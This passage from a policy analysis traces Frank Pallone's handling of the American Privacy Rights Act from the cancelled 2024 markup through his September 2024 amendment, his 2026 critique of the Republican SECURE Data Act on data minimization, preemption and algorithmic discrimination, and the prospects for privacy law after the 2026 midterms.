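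It is harder to tell how much of that opposition came from the private right of action. Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) gave it as the reason for the cancellation, and both Scalise and Carter had raised it. But a Republican committee aide told reporters that misinformation had been the "bigger issue" that week. The Washington Examiner's *Tech privacy bill hits roadblock with committee hearing delay* reported that some Republicans worried about the effects on smaller companies and law enforcement. The right to sue was probably the most important dispute, but settling it might not have saved the markup.

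Business groups had pressed the same objection for weeks. In mid-May, trade associations met aides to Johnson, Scalise and Majority Whip Tom Emmer for what a source called a "venting session", according to Axios' *Privacy bill facing hurdles in House* (2024). They complained about the private right of action, among other things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the cancellation in *APRA Markup Cancelation Is an Opportunity to Get Privacy Right* (2024) as a chance to revise the bill's rules on lawsuits and preemption. Business lobbying may well have strengthened the leaders' resistance, but it did not necessarily cause that resistance, because Republicans had opposed private lawsuits long before APRA.

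The evidence that the civil-rights campaign caused the cancellation is weaker. TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* attributed the cancellation to criticism from civil liberties groups, and The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* credited Rodgers and Pallone with deciding to pull the bill. But Pallone objected to the cancellation, and as ranking member he did not control the schedule. The timing also favors the other explanation, because Rodgers kept the markup on the calendar after receiving the coalition's letter and canceled it the morning after the leaders' call.

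The campaign could still have mattered by making Democratic votes less certain. Axios' *Inside the drama and disagreements ahead of APRA's markup* (2024) reported reservations among Democrats as well as disagreements among Republicans. Each Democrat who turned against the bill would have made Rodgers more dependent on Republicans whom their leaders were urging to wait.

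## Pallone's use of the bill from September 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, after the cancelled markup, Pallone offered a reduced version of APRA in committee, hoping to restart talks between the parties. In June 2026 he cited APRA as a better model than a new Republican privacy bill. He also said that APRA had included rules on algorithms, which was true of its first two drafts but not of the bill he had cosponsored.

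### The September 2024 amendment

On 18 September 2024 the full committee met to mark up 16 bills, including COPPA 2.0. Pallone proposed replacing the entire text of COPPA 2.0 with a modified APRA. His replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7890* (2024), included its own version of COPPA 2.0 as a second part. Adopting it would have turned a children's bill into a general privacy bill.

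IAPP (2024) reported that the amendment kept "foundational data minimization" but left out civil-rights protections, the private right of action and preemption. The amendment's table of contents fits that description. It lists sections on data minimization, privacy by design, data brokers, protections for people under 17, and enforcement by the FTC and the states, but none on discrimination, algorithms, private lawsuits or preemption of state laws.

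The amendment kept some of the June changes that had helped business, including the exemption for data on a person's own device and the slightly narrower definition of a data broker. But it defined consent strictly. A company would have to ask in a separate notice, make the option to refuse at least as prominent as the option to agree, and add no more than one extra step for people who refused.

Pallone set aside the bargain behind ADPPA and APRA by dropping both preemption and private lawsuits. Companies would have had to follow both federal and state law. That was unlikely to win over business groups such as America's Credit Unions, which opposed APRA and wanted both strong preemption and protection from "frivolous" suits. America's Credit Unions' *APRA amendment withdrawn during House committee markup* confirms that Pallone withdrew the amendment.

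Pallone said he had filed the amendment to start a "renewed bipartisan conversation" and find support for "a strong privacy foundation we can build on". Its withdrawal is weak evidence of how much support he had. IAPP reported that members withdrew every amendment they offered to the two main children's bills that day because they wanted to flag problems before a full House vote. Pallone also withdrew narrower amendments that would have added data minimization and data broker rules to COPPA 2.0. He argued, as he had in April, that APRA protected minors better.

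This time Pallone himself offered a text without civil-rights provisions. He called it a foundation, so the omission does not prove that he would have accepted a final law without them. However, he had already cosponsored a bill that lacked them in June.

Rodgers said she was open to improving COPPA 2.0 and that lobbying by large technology companies had "pivoted" from APRA to COPPA 2.0. The committee approved COPPA 2.0 by voice vote, but the bill did not become law, and APRA expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

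### The Republican bill of April 2026

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who had compared private lawsuits over privacy to patent trolling, became the committee's next chair. Democrats unanimously kept Pallone as ranking member, according to the New Jersey Globe's *Pallone chosen for another term as top Energy & Commerce Democrat*. In February 2025 Guthrie set up a working group of Republicans, led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania, to write a privacy bill. The group introduced its bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. Committee Democrats had no part in writing it, which Duball called a notable break with ADPPA and APRA in *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*.

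The bill would let people correct and delete their data. They could also opt out of its sale, targeted advertising, and profiling used for decisions with a legal effect, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Companies would need a person's consent to process sensitive data. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue. In 2022 Guthrie had wanted a limited right to sue, but his own bill had none.

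Pallone told Duball that the bill "protects corporations and their bottom line, not people's privacy". He explained his objections in more detail at a subcommittee hearing on 3 June.

### "Notice and consent" by a different name

The SECURE Data Act has a rule that its sponsors call data minimization. It would let companies collect only data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed. APRA would have limited them to data they needed for a service a person had requested or for a purpose listed in the bill. Pallone (2026), in *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act*, argued that the new rule was "just 'notice-and-consent' by a different name", because a company could write its own purposes into the fine print.

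Suppose the maker of a flashlight app wants to record which other apps are on a phone and sell that list to advertisers. The app does not need the list to work, so APRA would generally have prevented the maker from collecting it for sale. Under the SECURE Data Act, the maker could name the sale as a purpose in its privacy policy, and the list would then be necessary for that purpose. Users who found out about the sale could opt out.

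Pallone did not mention the stricter rule for sensitive data, under which the app could not collect a user's exact location until the user agreed. But that safeguard also depends on consent, and Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, doubted at the hearing how much online consent means. He said he often scrolls quickly through policies and automatically clicks "yes", Roll Call reported. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026) that the consent rule had broad exceptions, including for product development and internal research.

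Pallone's criticism of the bill's central rule is therefore sound. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC reached the same conclusion in her testimony, writing that the bill "does not require real data minimization" (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026).

### Preemption

The SECURE Data Act would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act" (Workforce Bulletin, *One Nation, One Privacy Law*). Pallone said this would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and Californians from deleting their data from all brokers in one step. He also listed state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breaches, civil rights and children's online safety.

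Two of these examples are linked to APRA. H.R. 8818 would have let people nationwide make a single deletion request like California's, which Pallone had asked for in April 2024. The SECURE Data Act would create an FTC registry of data brokers but no universal way to opt out, according to Duball. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law* noted that Maryland had based its data minimization rule on language from earlier bipartisan bills such as ADPPA and APRA. The Republican bill could thus undo Maryland's version of the kind of rule Pallone had failed to get through Congress.

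It is less certain that every law on Pallone's list would be preempted, because courts would have to decide how broadly to read "relates to." But the wording is broad, and Zweifel-Keegan, who follows privacy bills for IAPP, told StateScoop it was "very aggressive preemption language" (*House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws*, 2026).

Pallone's comparison with his own bills is weaker here. He said ADPPA and APRA recognized that a federal law "must exceed the strongest protections of any state". California's privacy regulator had argued that ADPPA did not meet that standard, and had asked that APRA set a floor that states could exceed. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) describes APRA's preemption as very broad and names Washington State's health data law among the stronger protections it would have preempted.

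### Discrimination and artificial intelligence

Pallone said Americans need a law that keeps companies from using their data to discriminate against them. He did not explain in detail how the SECURE Data Act fell short, but The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights did. The coalition said the bill would permit algorithmic discrimination and biased automated decisions. It also criticized the definition of sensitive data for leaving out inferences. For example, a company might infer someone's religion or disability from shopping records.

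Pallone argued that AI increases both the incentive to gather personal data and the harm that can result. He described chatbots that tailor recommendations to people's "unconscious wants" and algorithms that set prices using intimate details. A seller that knew a customer was desperate for a product could charge that customer more.

He added that the bill would leave states "forever barred" from dealing with new harms from AI. "Forever" is an overstatement because Congress could change the law, but states could wait a long time for that. Congress has tried for years to pass a general privacy law without success.

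### The sponsors' reply

According to StateScoop, Joyce said the bill drew on the laws of more than 20 states, including Republican-led, Democratic-led and politically mixed ones. Guthrie said the United States should compete with China on innovation rather than with Europe on regulation. Gus Bilirakis, who had cosponsored H.R. 8818 with Pallone and now chaired the subcommittee, argued that the existing state laws confused businesses and did nothing for people in states without one.

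Pallone accepted that the bill came from state laws but said Republicans had chosen the ones that industry liked. Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that technology companies had written the original draft for Washington State. When it failed there, she said, they took it to Virginia and then to other states so they could later present it to Congress as a consensus. If she is right, the number of states with similar laws partly reflects successful lobbying.

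Whether people would gain from the bill depends on where they live. Roll Call counted 22 states with privacy laws. People in the other 28 would get general privacy rights they now lack, while people in states such as Maryland and California could lose protections. Pallone's warning that "many Americans" would be worse off can therefore be true even if many others would be better off. The case for one national standard also does not determine how strict it should be, since ADPPA and APRA would have set national standards too.

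### Pallone's claim about algorithms

At the end of his statement, Pallone praised APRA and ADPPA as bipartisan compromises that prioritized data minimization, protected children and teenagers, and "included algorithmic accountability measures".

ADPPA and APRA's drafts of April and May 2024 included such measures, but H.R. 8818, the bill Pallone cosponsored, did not. Its data minimization rules would still have limited the personal data a company could feed into an algorithm, but the bill did not specifically require anyone to check the results for bias. The table compares these versions with the Republican bill.

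| Question | APRA, May 2024 draft | H.R. 8818, June 2024 | Pallone's amendment, September 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must large companies assess algorithms for harm? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can people opt out of automated decisions? | Yes, on matters such as housing and jobs | No | No | Yes, from profiling for decisions with a legal effect |
| Can individuals sue? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
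| Does it displace state privacy laws? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No such section | Yes, any that relate to the act |

Unlike H.R. 8818, the Republican SECURE Data Act might let a rental applicant refuse profiling for an automated decision, if the landlord's decision counted as having a legal effect.

Pallone may have meant APRA as Rodgers and Cantwell first wrote it, or he may have been speaking loosely about two bills at once. His statement did not mention the removal of civil-rights protections from APRA. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was more exact in a letter the same day. It noted the removal and contrasted the SECURE Data Act with earlier bipartisan legislation "considered and passed by the Committee". Only ADPPA fits that description, because the full committee never voted on APRA.

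### Privacy law after the 2026 elections

The SECURE Data Act had its hearing in June but made no formal progress over the summer. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026), as saved at the end of August, listed no action after the bill was introduced and referred to committees on 21 April. In September Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing that year was "vanishingly small". He cited the short time left and the lack of a bipartisan bill with momentum, though he expected the Republican text to influence later debate. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date given in Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

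Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress after the November 2026 elections, with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

Pallone is expected to chair Energy and Commerce, as he did from 2019 to 2023. The day after the election, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) described him as "in line" to lead the committee. The appointment was apparently not yet settled in early December. K&L Gates expected parties to make many such decisions informally over the ten weeks after 10 November and formalize them in January. On 2 December, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for next Speaker, was still announcing who would lead the party panel that recommends committee chairs (Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz,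 *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee*, 2026).

Pallone had apparently not announced a new privacy bill by then either. After the election he promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech", and he has been investigating companies that set personalized prices. In July he told Siegel that regulating data centers was "a top priority" (*Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). His clearest recent statement on privacy legislation is from June, when he called a compromise like ADPPA or APRA "the only path forward".

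As chair, Pallone could schedule the markup that Rodgers had to cancel, and Republican leaders could no longer keep a bill off the House floor. He would still need Republican votes, because 54 Senate seats would leave Democrats six short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump could veto anything that passed. Recent talks give little reason for optimism. In March 2026 Pallone said that months of "aggressive bipartisan talks" with Guthrie about children's online safety had ended without agreement.

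The dispute over preemption has also become harder to settle. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the committee approved ADPPA in 2022. More than 20 have them now, and Quinlan reported that new laws will take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. Businesses have more reason to want a single national standard, but Democrats who agreed to one would give up more state protections than in 2022.
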